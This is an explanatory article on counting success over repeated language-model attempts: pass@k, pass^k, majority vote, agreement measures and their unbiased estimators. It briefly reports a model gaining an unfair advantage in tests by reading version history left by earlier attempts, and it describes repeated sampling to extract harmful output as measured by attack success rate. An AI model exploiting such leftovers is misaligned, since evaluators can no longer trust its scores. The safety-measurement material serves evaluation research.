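# Counting success over repeated attempts in language model evaluation: pass@k, agreement between runs and majority vote

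## What is recorded when a model attempts the same item several times

Researchers measure what large language models can do with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks (items) with some way of telling a good response from a bad one. A model given the same item twice often responds differently, and it can be right the first time and wrong the second. Evaluators who run a benchmark several times therefore have to decide what counts as success. They can credit an item if any attempt succeeded, only if every attempt did, or if the most frequent answer is correct. They can also give credit in proportion to the share of correct attempts.

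The same set of attempts can score 0 under one of these rules and 100% under another. Two of the rules, pass@k and pass^k, have names that differ by a single character.

### Why attempts differ

Some of the variation is deliberate. Before each token the model computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software turns these scores into probabilities qᵢ and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how evenly the probabilities spread:

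qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate this with a customer-support agent (an agent is a program that lets a model call tools, read the results and continue over many steps). Four possible next moves have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1, the highest-scoring move, looking up the customer's order, has a probability of 0.637, so the agent does something else in more than a third of runs. That probability rises to 0.869 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at T = 2. Once two runs differ at one token, everything later builds on different text and often on different tool results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs, and found that runs often diverge within the first few per cent of their tokens.

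Repeated runs can produce different texts even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 from one Qwen3 model. They got 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

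The cause is rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of the sum. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects that order. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a change in the last digit is enough to reverse their ranking. When the researchers substituted arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical, though generation was slower. More than a year later, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes the problem as current. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) identifies another cause, servers' reuse of stored computation, which makes outputs diverge even when every request runs alone.

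These differences affect the scores. At temperature 0, one agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the items, depending on the run.

Attempts can also differ because of conditions outside the model. An agent may query a live database, load a web page that has changed since yesterday, or run into a timeout. Fixing the seed of the random number generator controls the draws, but as Hydari and Iqbal point out, it does not prevent a web page from changing.

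### What makes an attempt fresh

An attempt is one complete run on an item, started afresh and graded separately. For a multiple-choice question, starting afresh takes little more than a new conversation. For agents, Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a clean environment for every attempt, because in some internal tests its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous attempts. Such later attempts continue the earlier ones, so counting them as new attempts inflates the number of successes.

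Evaluators also have to say where one attempt ends. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents repair software that they can also operate on screen, starts each attempt with a new copy of the project. If the agent tests its repair, sees it fail and revises it, that counts as part of the same attempt. A run also counts as one attempt if the connection to the model drops and the request is sent again, which one of the benchmark's set-ups allows up to ten times.

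Errors in the connection or the test system can stop an attempt from finishing. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which makes 20 attempts at each of its business tasks, counts such attempts as failures. This is reasonable if the eventual user would encounter the same errors, but misleading if the aim is to learn what the model can do.

### The table behind every score

The results can be laid out as a table with a row for each item and a column for each attempt. Each cell holds the model's answer and a mark of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The mark comes from a grader, which may be a suite of software tests, an answer key, a program that inspects the final state of a database, or another model. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, a medical-records benchmark (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the answer key itself comes from a group of models, whose verdicts the researchers calibrated against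 those of clinicians.

Graders make mistakes, and these can affect a score more than anything else does. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. Among other faults, the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after repairs to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive agent program for running the model.

For many purposes, one can reduce a row to two numbers: n, the number of attempts, and c, the number that succeeded. The spread of c across items is already informative. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a set of 200 questions for agents that use a scientific simulator, reports four runs of GPT-5.1 under one protocol. The model was always right or always wrong on 41% of the items. On the other 59% it was right in some runs and wrong in others, which a single run could not have shown.

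Behind c lies a quantity that nobody observes directly, the per-item success probability p. This is the chance that one attempt succeeds on a given item. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat it as a fixed, generally unknown number for each item: repeating the attempt changes the outcome and leaves p where it was. If the attempts are independent and all share the same p, then c follows a binomial distribution, the same one that governs the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin:

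P(c successes in n attempts) = C(n, c) · pᶜ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶜ

Here C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose which c of the n attempts succeed. If p = 0.6 and n = 5, the most likely result is three successes, but its probability is only 35%. The probability of five successes is about 8%, and that of none is about 1%. So the observed share c/n is a rough guide to p for any single item, and five successes in five attempts do not establish that p is 1. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, states that its results can be read as probabilities for new attempts only if attempts are independent and identically distributed for a given task and a fixed configuration. Real attempts can violate these conditions.

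The value of p also varies from item to item, and an average can hide that variation. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of tasks and 0.8 on the rest. Its average is 0.35, which is not its success probability on any task.

The value of p depends on the prompt, the settings, the equipment and the grader as well as the model. Changing the temperature alone can make a large difference. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of items at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, inside the same agent program. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 that kept the model, agent program and tasks constant and varied only the computing resources available to the agent. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between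 the tightest limits and no limits.

*EHR-RobustGym* (2026), another medical benchmark, makes four attempts per question, and for most of its models two of these run at temperature 0 and two at 0.6. The resulting c pools attempts from two settings that may have different values of p, so it describes those four runs but does not estimate how the model would do at either temperature.

### The counts

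The following are the measures in common use. The right-hand column shows which part of each cell they draw on.

| Measure | Definition | Draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate (pass@1) | Share of correct attempts on each item, averaged over items | Grades |
| pass@k, or coverage | Probability that at least one of k attempts on an item succeeds, averaged over items | Grades |
| pass^k, or all-success rate | Probability that all k attempts on an item succeed, averaged over items | Grades |
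| Majority-vote accuracy | Share of items on which the most frequent answer is correct | Answers, then the grade of the winner |
| Unanimity, or total agreement rate | Share of items on which all attempts give the same answer, right or wrong | Answers |
| Pairwise agreement | Share of pairs of attempts on an item that give the same answer, averaged over items | Answers |

"Majority" is loose usage. The winning answer needs only more votes than any other, which is strictly a plurality.

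### Three models with the same average

Suppose three models each attempt ten items five times per item, and each model gets 30 of its 50 attempts right. Each model's mean success rate is 0.6.

Model A gets six items right all five times and four items wrong all five times, giving the same wrong answer each time it attempts one of those four. Model B gets every item right three times out of five, and its two wrong answers on each item differ. Model C gets four items right five times, four items right twice and two items right once, and its wrong answers on any one item are all the same.

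When a model attempts each item five times, pass@5 is the share of items with at least one success, and pass^5 is the share with five successes. Calculating either measure for a smaller k requires a formula.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| pass@5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| pass^5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
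| Unanimity | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Pairwise agreement | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.68 |

Pairwise agreement is the fraction of pairs of attempts whose answers match, and five attempts make ten pairs. On each of Model B's items, the three correct answers form the only three matching pairs, which gives 0.3. On the four items Model C answers correctly every time, all ten pairs match, which gives 1.0. On the four items it gets right twice, one pair of correct answers and three pairs of wrong answers match, which gives 0.4. On the two items it gets right once, the four wrong answers form six matching pairs, which gives 0.6. Model C's average over the ten items is (4 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.68.

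Model B has the top score in some rows and a very low one in others. Model A gives the same answer on every attempt at an item, but that answer is wrong on four items in ten. Model C matches Model B on pass@5, but its score falls sharply under majority vote because its most common answer is wrong on six items. That drop depends on the answers as well as the grades. If the three wrong answers on each item Model C got right twice had all been different, the correct answer would have won the vote on those items, and Model C's majority-vote accuracy would have been at least 0.8 with the same grades.

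The counts in this example are more even than chance would usually produce. A model with p = 0.6 on all ten items would score exactly three out of five on every item only about once in 41,000 tries. But the same pattern appears in real results. In the eight-run results of *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have the same mean success rate, 0.44, but their pass^8 figures are 0.18 and 0.13. On the 36 web tasks of Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tie at 52.8% over three attempts. Fable 5 solved more tasks at least once (61.1% against 58.3%), while Sol solved more tasks every time (44.4% against 41.7%). Each of those gaps is a single task, too small to support much of a conclusion. The contrast is larger in *Bank-World*, which has 25 tasks and eight attempts at each. In one setting, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once and none every time, while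 a Claude Opus model solved 17 at least once and six every time.

### Which user each count serves

Coverage is useful to people who can easily check candidates and keep whichever one works, such as a programmer with a good set of tests. It is of little use to anyone who cannot check them, because pass@k does not select a final response, as *EHR-RobustGym* notes. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that program business software, reports pass^5 instead of pass@k because retrying does not match how its intended users work. Anthropic likewise recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect the agent to work every time.

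The majority vote suits a user who can run the model several times but needs a single answer and cannot test whether it is correct. The mean success rate fits the most common case, in which a user runs the model once per job and wants to know how many jobs it will get right.

Unanimity and pairwise agreement need no answer key, so people can use them on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. For example, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) puts each multiple-choice question to a model ten times and labels the model "sure" if nine or ten answers match, but warns that a sure answer can be wrong.

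## Counting an item as solved if any attempt succeeds

A programmer who tests twenty versions of a function and keeps one loses only a little computing time on the other nineteen, which is why pass@k suits such users. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So for a single item, before averaging over the benchmark,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

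### When one success is enough

The mean success rate can mislead people who can easily check answers. Suppose an erratic model has a one in ten chance of solving any item on each attempt, while a steady model always solves a fifth of the items and never solves the rest. The steady model has twice the mean success rate, 0.2 against 0.1. But with twenty attempts per item, the erratic model will solve about 88% of the items and the steady one still only 20%. A programmer with tests or a mathematician with a computer proof checker should therefore prefer the erratic model. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where a model may propose many solutions as long as one works.

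Retrying need not take many attempts. A user who stops at the first success makes 1/p attempts on average, which is ten for the erratic model.

Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, accepts this argument for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no person waiting on the result, but objects that few tasks are like that. Someone who has to read every attempt, and finds that one in ten worked, will think the tool is poor. Brooker compares such a tool to a twenty-sided die, which lands on any given number in 5% of rolls but has a "pass@100" of 99.4% for that number. This is a good objection to quoting pass@k to people who have to deal with the failures. It does not apply to the programmer, who loses almost nothing when an attempt fails.

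Pass@k is also the right measure when the "success" is a harmful outcome that only has to happen once. Someone trying to extract dangerous instructions from a model can repeat the same request until the model gives a compliant reply. Researchers who study such attacks report an attack success rate at k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) defines it the same way as pass@k, with a successful attack in place of a correct answer.

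Harm can also occur without an attacker. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. (The paper rounds this probability to 1, which is the expected number.) If the queries differ in risk, with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ).

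Safety tests that draw one output per query are badly suited to finding rare unwanted behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports that many queries produce the unwanted behaviour with a probability above zero but below 0.01. A single output misses behaviour that rare more than 99% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that repeated sampling on 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the model, eventually produced at least one harmful output for significantly more of the requests than single outputs did.

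### From search budgets to pass@k

The measure comes from research on program synthesis, the automatic writing of code. Researchers often scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution, even though programs that look different can do the same thing. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) ran the programs instead. Their system translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description in ordinary language, into C++. A translation model proposed up to 100 candidates for each line, and a search procedure combined them into whole programs, starting with the most probable combination. The procedure compiled each program and ran it on public tests, stopping when a program passed or the budget ran out.

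Kulal and colleagues called their measure "success rate at B", the share of test cases for which the system produced an accepted program within B trials. The rate was 44.7% with 100 trials, compared with 25.6% for the most probable translation alone. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) used the same data and a similar measure, the fraction of problems solved within B attempts.

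Unlike the attempts behind pass@k, these trials were not independent, because the search never tried the same program twice and, in its improved versions, a compilation error changed what it tried next. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ therefore does not describe them. Even unlimited trials would not have solved every program. On one of the two test sets, 44.8% of the programs had at least one line for which no candidate was correct, which capped the success rate at 55.2%. The system also had to submit a single program, chosen using the public tests, and that program had to pass hidden tests as well.

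Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave pass@k its present form in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They credited the measure to Kulal and colleagues, but applied it to independent attempts. Their paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100 (the paper's results table has 72.3%). GPT-3, the general-purpose model Codex was based on, solved none. These scores don't reflect the performance of current models, but evaluators still use the paper's method of calculating pass@k.

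### Estimating pass@k from n attempts

Evaluators can't observe p, so they have to estimate pass@k from recorded attempts. The obvious way is to make k attempts and score the item 1 if any of them succeeds and 0 otherwise. This is right on average, but for pass@100 it uses 100 attempts to produce a single yes or no, and the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead made n = 200 attempts per item and used them to estimate pass@k for every k up to 100.

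Their method asks what would have happened if the evaluator had made only k of the n attempts. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts out of n. If c attempts succeeded, n − c failed, and C(n − c, k) of the possible choices contain nothing but failures. The share of choices with at least one success is therefore

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

An item with two successes in ten attempts has an estimated pass@5 of 1 − 56/252 = 0.778, because 56 of the 252 ways to choose five attempts use only the eight failures. When k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the share of correct attempts.

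The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment would approach the true value. Any group of k attempts chosen before running them, such as the first k, has probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of containing a success, which is the quantity being estimated. The formula gives the share of all groups of k among the n attempts that contain a success, so its expected value is the average of these equal probabilities. Overlap between the groups doesn't change this, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values even when the parts are not independent.

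Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by algebra. Since c follows a binomial distribution, the expected share of groups without a success is

E[C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)] = Σᵢ [C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) · pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where i runs over the possible numbers of successes from 0 to n − k. Writing out the factorials shows that C(n − i, k) · C(n, i) / C(n, k) equals C(n − k, i). After that substitution, (1 − p)ᵏ comes out as a common factor:

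(1 − p)ᵏ · Σᵢ C(n − k, i) · pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻ⁱ = (1 − p)ᵏ

The remaining sum is over all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n − k attempts, so it equals 1. Subtracting the whole expression from 1 gives pass@k.

Both proofs hold only if k is at most n. With ten attempts, for example, there are no groups of twenty to count. No other formula can give an unbiased estimate for k above n, because whatever score an evaluator assigns to each value of c, its expected value is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, whereas 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ has degree k. Estimating pass@k for larger k requires assumptions about how p is distributed across items.

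The evaluator must also fix n in advance. If p = 0.5 and the evaluator stops at the first success, c is always 1, and c/n averages about 0.69 instead of 0.5 because early successes end the run. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem in one of their datasets. The researchers who collected it attacked each prompt in batches of 60 until an attack worked or they reached 10,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues judge the effect on their main results to be minor and suggest a different distribution to correct for it.

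### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

Substituting the observed share c/n into the definition gives 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, which tends to underestimate pass@k. For the item with two successes in ten, this plug-in estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672, well below 0.778. Lee (2025), in *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4*, works through the case of three successes, where the gap is a little smaller. The table compares the two estimates for several values of c.

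| Successes in 10 attempts | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Plug-in estimate of pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

Chen and colleagues explain the difference as two ways of drawing k attempts from the n recorded ones. The plug-in formula corresponds to putting each attempt back before the next draw, so the same failure can be drawn twice, and the second draw adds no new chance of success. The unbiased formula corresponds to drawing without putting anything back, so all k attempts are different, as they would be in a real series of k.

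If p really is 0.2 for the item in the example, then 0.672 is exactly right and 0.778 is too high. But the evaluator does not know p, and an item with p = 0.2 will often produce one success or three instead of two. The plug-in estimate falls by 0.26 with one success but rises by only 0.16 with three, because each additional success raises it by less than the one before. Over many repetitions of the ten attempts, the plug-in estimate therefore averages 0.594, while the unbiased estimate averages the correct 0.672.

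In general, the plug-in estimate 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ is too low on average when k is 2 or more and p lies strictly between 0 and 1. This is because (1 − x)ᵏ is a convex function of x, which means its graph bends upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, so the average of (1 − c/n)ᵏ is at least (1 − p)ᵏ. Subtracting both from 1 reverses the inequality.

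The error shrinks slowly as the number of attempts grows. Chen and colleagues found that some of it remained even when n was more than five times k. An item with p = 0.01 has a true pass@100 of 0.634, but the plug-in estimate averages 0.47 with 100 attempts and 0.60 with 500. An evaluator who used this estimate could report a 13-point improvement just by running the same model on the same item 500 times instead of 100.

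Lee adds that no other unbiased estimate has a smaller variance than the one given by Chen and colleagues' formula. That estimate can still be very uncertain when n is close to k.

### Calculating it on a computer

The formula involves enormous numbers. For n = 200 and k = 100, C(n, k) is about 9 × 10⁵⁸, and dividing one such number by another can cause numerical errors. Most of the factors cancel, however, and Chen and colleagues use what remains:

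C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) · (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) · … · (1 − k/n)

The product has one factor for each success. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, it is (1 − 5/9) · (1 − 5/10) = 0.222, and subtracting this from 1 gives 0.778 as before.

If there are fewer than k failures, every group of k attempts must contain a success, so the estimate is 1. The published code checks for this case before multiplying. The true pass@k can still be below 1. With six successes in ten attempts, the estimated pass@5 is 1, but an item with p = 0.6 has a true pass@5 of 0.990. An item with no successes gets an estimate of 0 for every k.

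### How the score grows with k

Chen and colleagues illustrate HumanEval with three problems that Codex solves in a single attempt with very different probabilities p. Codex has to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list (p = 0.9), one that sums the odd numbers in even positions (p = 0.17), and one that decodes a string whose characters have been rotated in groups of three (p = 0.005). The table gives 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for each problem.

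| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | Attempts for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to each number | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| Sum selected odd numbers | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 | 17 |
| Decode rotated string | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 | 598 |
| Average | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 | |

Most of the gain in pass@k between one attempt and ten comes from the odd-number problem. Between ten and 100, it comes mainly from the decoding problem, which contributed almost nothing at k = 10. Beyond 100, only the decoding problem has room to improve. A benchmark's pass@100 thus depends largely on items that the model nearly always fails. Success on those items may reflect ability, a lucky guess or a faulty grader.

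The averaging over items has to come last. Putting the mean success rate of 0.358 into the formula gives a pass@10 of 0.988, when the true average is 0.631. This treats every item as if it had p = 0.358, but the chance of solving a hard item rises much more slowly with repeated attempts. The error is in the opposite direction to the plug-in bias and can be much larger.

A run of failures is also hard to interpret. In 200 attempts at the decoding problem, the chance of no success is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happened, the item's estimated pass@k would be 0 for every k. Anthropic advises that when the best current models have no success in 100 attempts at an item, the specification or grader is most often broken, and evaluators should check both. When Chen and colleagues collected training problems for Codex, they similarly made 100 attempts at each candidate problem and discarded those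 with no success as either ambiguous or too difficult.

### The best temperature rises with k

The best temperature for pass@1 is usually different from the best one for pass@100. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100. They attribute this to diversity, since a higher temperature produces more varied attempts and pass@k gives credit if any of them is correct.

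The effect comes from changes in each item's success probability, p. For example, a model at low temperature might always use its most likely approach, which is right on one item and wrong on another. Then p is 1 for the first item and 0 for the second, and both pass@1 and pass@100 are 0.5. At a higher temperature the model varies its approach more, so p falls to 0.6 on the first item and rises to 0.03 on the second, where the model now occasionally uses an approach that works. Pass@1 falls to 0.315, but pass@100 rises to 0.976, because 100 attempts are almost certain to include a success on the first item and have a 95% chance of including one on the second.

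A later version of Codex, trained further on correct functions, did best at temperature 0 when given one attempt and at temperature 1 when given 100 attempts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra training had narrowed the range of its outputs, so it needed more randomness to produce variety.

Other ways of choosing tokens involve the same trade-off. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and can fill in its tokens in any order. Filling in the most certain tokens first improves pass@1, but pass@k then levels off early. Fang and colleagues prove that such a rule limits variety. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and fills in a token only when its top choice has a probability of at least 95%, it has in effect fewer than 2.1 options per token on average. On HumanEval, two rules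 for choosing the next token gave the same model a pass@1 of 72.5% and 58.4%, but almost the same pass@k at a larger k (90.5% and 90.3%).

This complicates comparing pass@1 with pass@100. Chen and colleagues plotted both against model size, using temperature 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so each curve shows the model's best performance for that k. But because p depends on temperature, the distance between the curves doesn't measure the gain from making 99 more attempts at the same temperature. On another benchmark, they used temperature 0.6 for every k and noted that a lower temperature could have improved pass@1.

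### Who picks the successful attempt

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k attempts, picked by an oracle that knows the tests. A programmer who already has those tests can pick an attempt the same way. But a user who wants code completed while typing usually has no tests and does not want to read 100 suggestions.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the score depends on the oracle. The later version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt, and 77.5% when the tests selected the best of 100. Without the tests, they chose the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token, a measure of how likely the text is under the model, and this solved 44.5%. For another 33% of the problems, the model had produced a correct function but this rule did not select it. Ranking by total rather than average log-probability could do slightly worse than choosing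 at random.

A partial check can recover much more. APPS is a set of programming problems whose descriptions include a few example inputs with their correct outputs. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 solutions per problem with Codex, kept those that gave the correct outputs on three such examples, and graded them on the full tests. The table gives the share of problems solved at each difficulty level.

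| APPS level | One attempt | Any of 100 | Any of 1,000 | One attempt from those that pass the three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.1% | 20.2% | 25.0% | 22.8% |
| Interview | 0.1% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

On the introductory problems, the three examples in the question were enough to get most of the benefit of an oracle with 1,000 attempts. The gap is wider on the interview problems, so some wrong solutions there must have passed the examples. The last column reports a measure close to the one Kulal and colleagues used in 2019, when their system had to use public tests to choose one program to submit to hidden tests.

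Lee suggests that a pass@10 far above pass@1 shows developers where extra attempts could make a product more reliable. Better selection among the attempts could raise the success rate by at most the gap between the two scores. As the APPS and HumanEval results show, the product's actual gain depends on the check it can run without an answer key.

### Counting unit tests as attempts

The formula gives meaningless results if n and c count the wrong things. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe an implementation that used the number of unit tests run on a single submission as n and the number that passed as c. They say this is current practice in benchmarks for coding agents, but the only faulty code they show is from their own framework, CodeBench.

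They give an example with two submissions, each of which passes 40% of its tests. One passes 4 tests out of 10, and with k = 5 the formula returns 1 − C(6, 5)/C(10, 5) = 0.976. The other passes 2 out of 5, and the formula returns 1.000 because three failures are fewer than k. Both submissions fail under the usual rule that a program must pass all its tests. The formula here gives the chance that five tests picked at random include at least one that passed. We learn very little about the program from this chance, which also changes with the number of tests written.

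Unit tests also break the assumption of independence. Unlike attempts that start afresh, all the tests in a suite run on the same program, so one bug can make many of them fail together.

To see how large the error could be, Jiang and colleagues simulated three agents making eight runs at each of ten tasks. The faulty calculation gave pass@5 scores of 0.96 to 0.98. The correct calculation, in which n is the number of runs and c is the number of fully successful runs, gave 0.125 for one agent and 0 for the other two. The order of the agents did not change. Because the data are synthetic, they don't show how often published benchmarks contain the error.

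Jiang and colleagues call the corrected score "reliability@k", but it is ordinary pass@k, calculated over whole runs. The name can mislead, because the score still gives full credit for one success in k. For example, the agent that scored 0.125 on ten tasks with eight runs each must have succeeded once on each of two tasks and never on the others. It therefore succeeded in 2 of 80 runs, a mean success rate of 0.025.

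They also ran a real agent once on each of five repairs from SWE-Bench-Verified. On average the agent's code passed 80% of the tests, but the agent completed only one repair. In one failed repair, all 644 tests that had passed before the change still passed, but both tests of the requested change failed. If each test were counted as an attempt, with n = 646 and c = 644, the formula would give that failed repair a pass@5 of 1.

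## Counting only items solved on every attempt

Supporters of pass^k argue that failed attempts can't always be discarded. A programmer can delete nineteen failed versions of a function, but an agent asked to handle an airline refund or a booking gets only one attempt, and a failure affects the customer.

Inconsistency can itself cause harm. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that approves a refund request on three attempts and denies the same request on two. Two customers in identical circumstances could get different answers, which may expose the company to legal claims. They argue that inconsistency matters less for a coding assistant, whose user reviews the output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it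 acts without human review.

Strictly speaking, a user who gets one attempt is a reason to report the mean success rate, which is the share of such users the agent would serve correctly. What pass^k adds is whether the same request goes well every time someone makes it. If attempts are independent, then for a single item

pass^k = pᵏ

An item with p = 0.9 looks nearly solved, but the chance of eight successes in a row is only 43%.

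### The customer-service benchmark behind pass^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, in which an agent looks up records, follows a written company policy and changes a database. A second language model plays the customer. At the end, the grader compares the database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent told the customer what they needed to know.

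The simulated customer words the same request differently on each attempt, so pass^k in this benchmark also tests whether an agent can cope with ordinary variation in conversation. The best agent at the time, based on GPT-4o, solved 61% of retail tasks on an average attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Newer models show the same kind of gap. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use, Kimi-K3 solved 88% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 59% every time.

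### Estimating pass^k from n attempts

The estimate uses the same idea as the one for pass@k. Of the C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from the n recorded ones, C(c, k) contain only successes, so

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If c is smaller than k, the estimate is 0. It is unbiased for the same reason as the estimate of pass@k. Each group of k attempts has probability pᵏ of containing only successes, and the formula averages over all groups.

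The plug-in estimate (c/n)ᵏ is too high on average, whereas the plug-in estimate of pass@k is too low. This again follows from Jensen's inequality, since xᵏ is convex.

If an agent succeeds on eight of ten attempts at an item, the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is C(8, 8)/C(10, 8) = 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in estimate is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. The table shows both estimates for other results, and how often each result would occur if the true value of p were 0.8.

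| Successes in 10 attempts | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Plug-in estimate of pass^8 | Probability if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 0 | 0.058 or less | 0.322 |
| 8 | 0.022 | 0.168 | 0.302 |
| 9 | 0.200 | 0.430 | 0.268 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.107 |

For p = 0.8, the true pass^8 is 0.168. Over many sets of ten attempts, the unbiased estimate averages exactly that, while the plug-in estimate averages 0.287. But the unbiased estimate from a single set is usually close to 0, and about one time in nine it is 1. It is near 0.168 only when nine of the ten attempts succeed, which gives 0.200.

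This happens because k is close to n. Any eight attempts chosen from ten overlap heavily, so the 45 groups contain little more information than one group. A single failure lowers the estimate from 1 to 1 − k/n, which is 0.2 here. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.30, nearly twice the true value. With 24 attempts the standard deviation would be 0.16, still large for one item. Averaging over many items reduces the noise, so pass^8 can be informative for a benchmark even when it gives very little information about any single item.

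Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) use this example in *AgentWorld*, a framework for testing agents on simulated users. They describe an agent with eight successes in ten attempts as having an 80% success rate, and conclude that the chance of eight users in a row having a good experience is only 2.2%. Ten attempts don't support that conclusion. If the success rate were 80%, the chance would be 16.8%. If we know only that eight of ten attempts succeeded, a standard 95% interval for p runs from 0.49 to 0.94, which puts pass^8 anywhere between 0.3% and 63%.

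Eight users in a row would also usually bring different requests, whereas pass^8 measures eight attempts at the same one. Suppose an agent always handles half of all request types correctly and always fails on the other half. Its pass^8 is 0.5, but if eight users bring randomly chosen requests, the chance that it handles all eight correctly is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%.

### Allowing a few failures

Requiring every attempt to succeed may be stricter than a user needs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed G-Pass@k, which requires only a set share τ of the k attempts to succeed. With m = ⌈τk⌉, the smallest whole number of successes that meets the threshold, the estimate for one item is

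G-Pass@k(τ) = Σⱼ C(c, j) · C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k)

where j runs from m up to the smaller of c and k. Each term is the share of groups with exactly j successes. At τ = 1 the measure is pass^k, and when τ is small enough to require only one success, it is pass@k.

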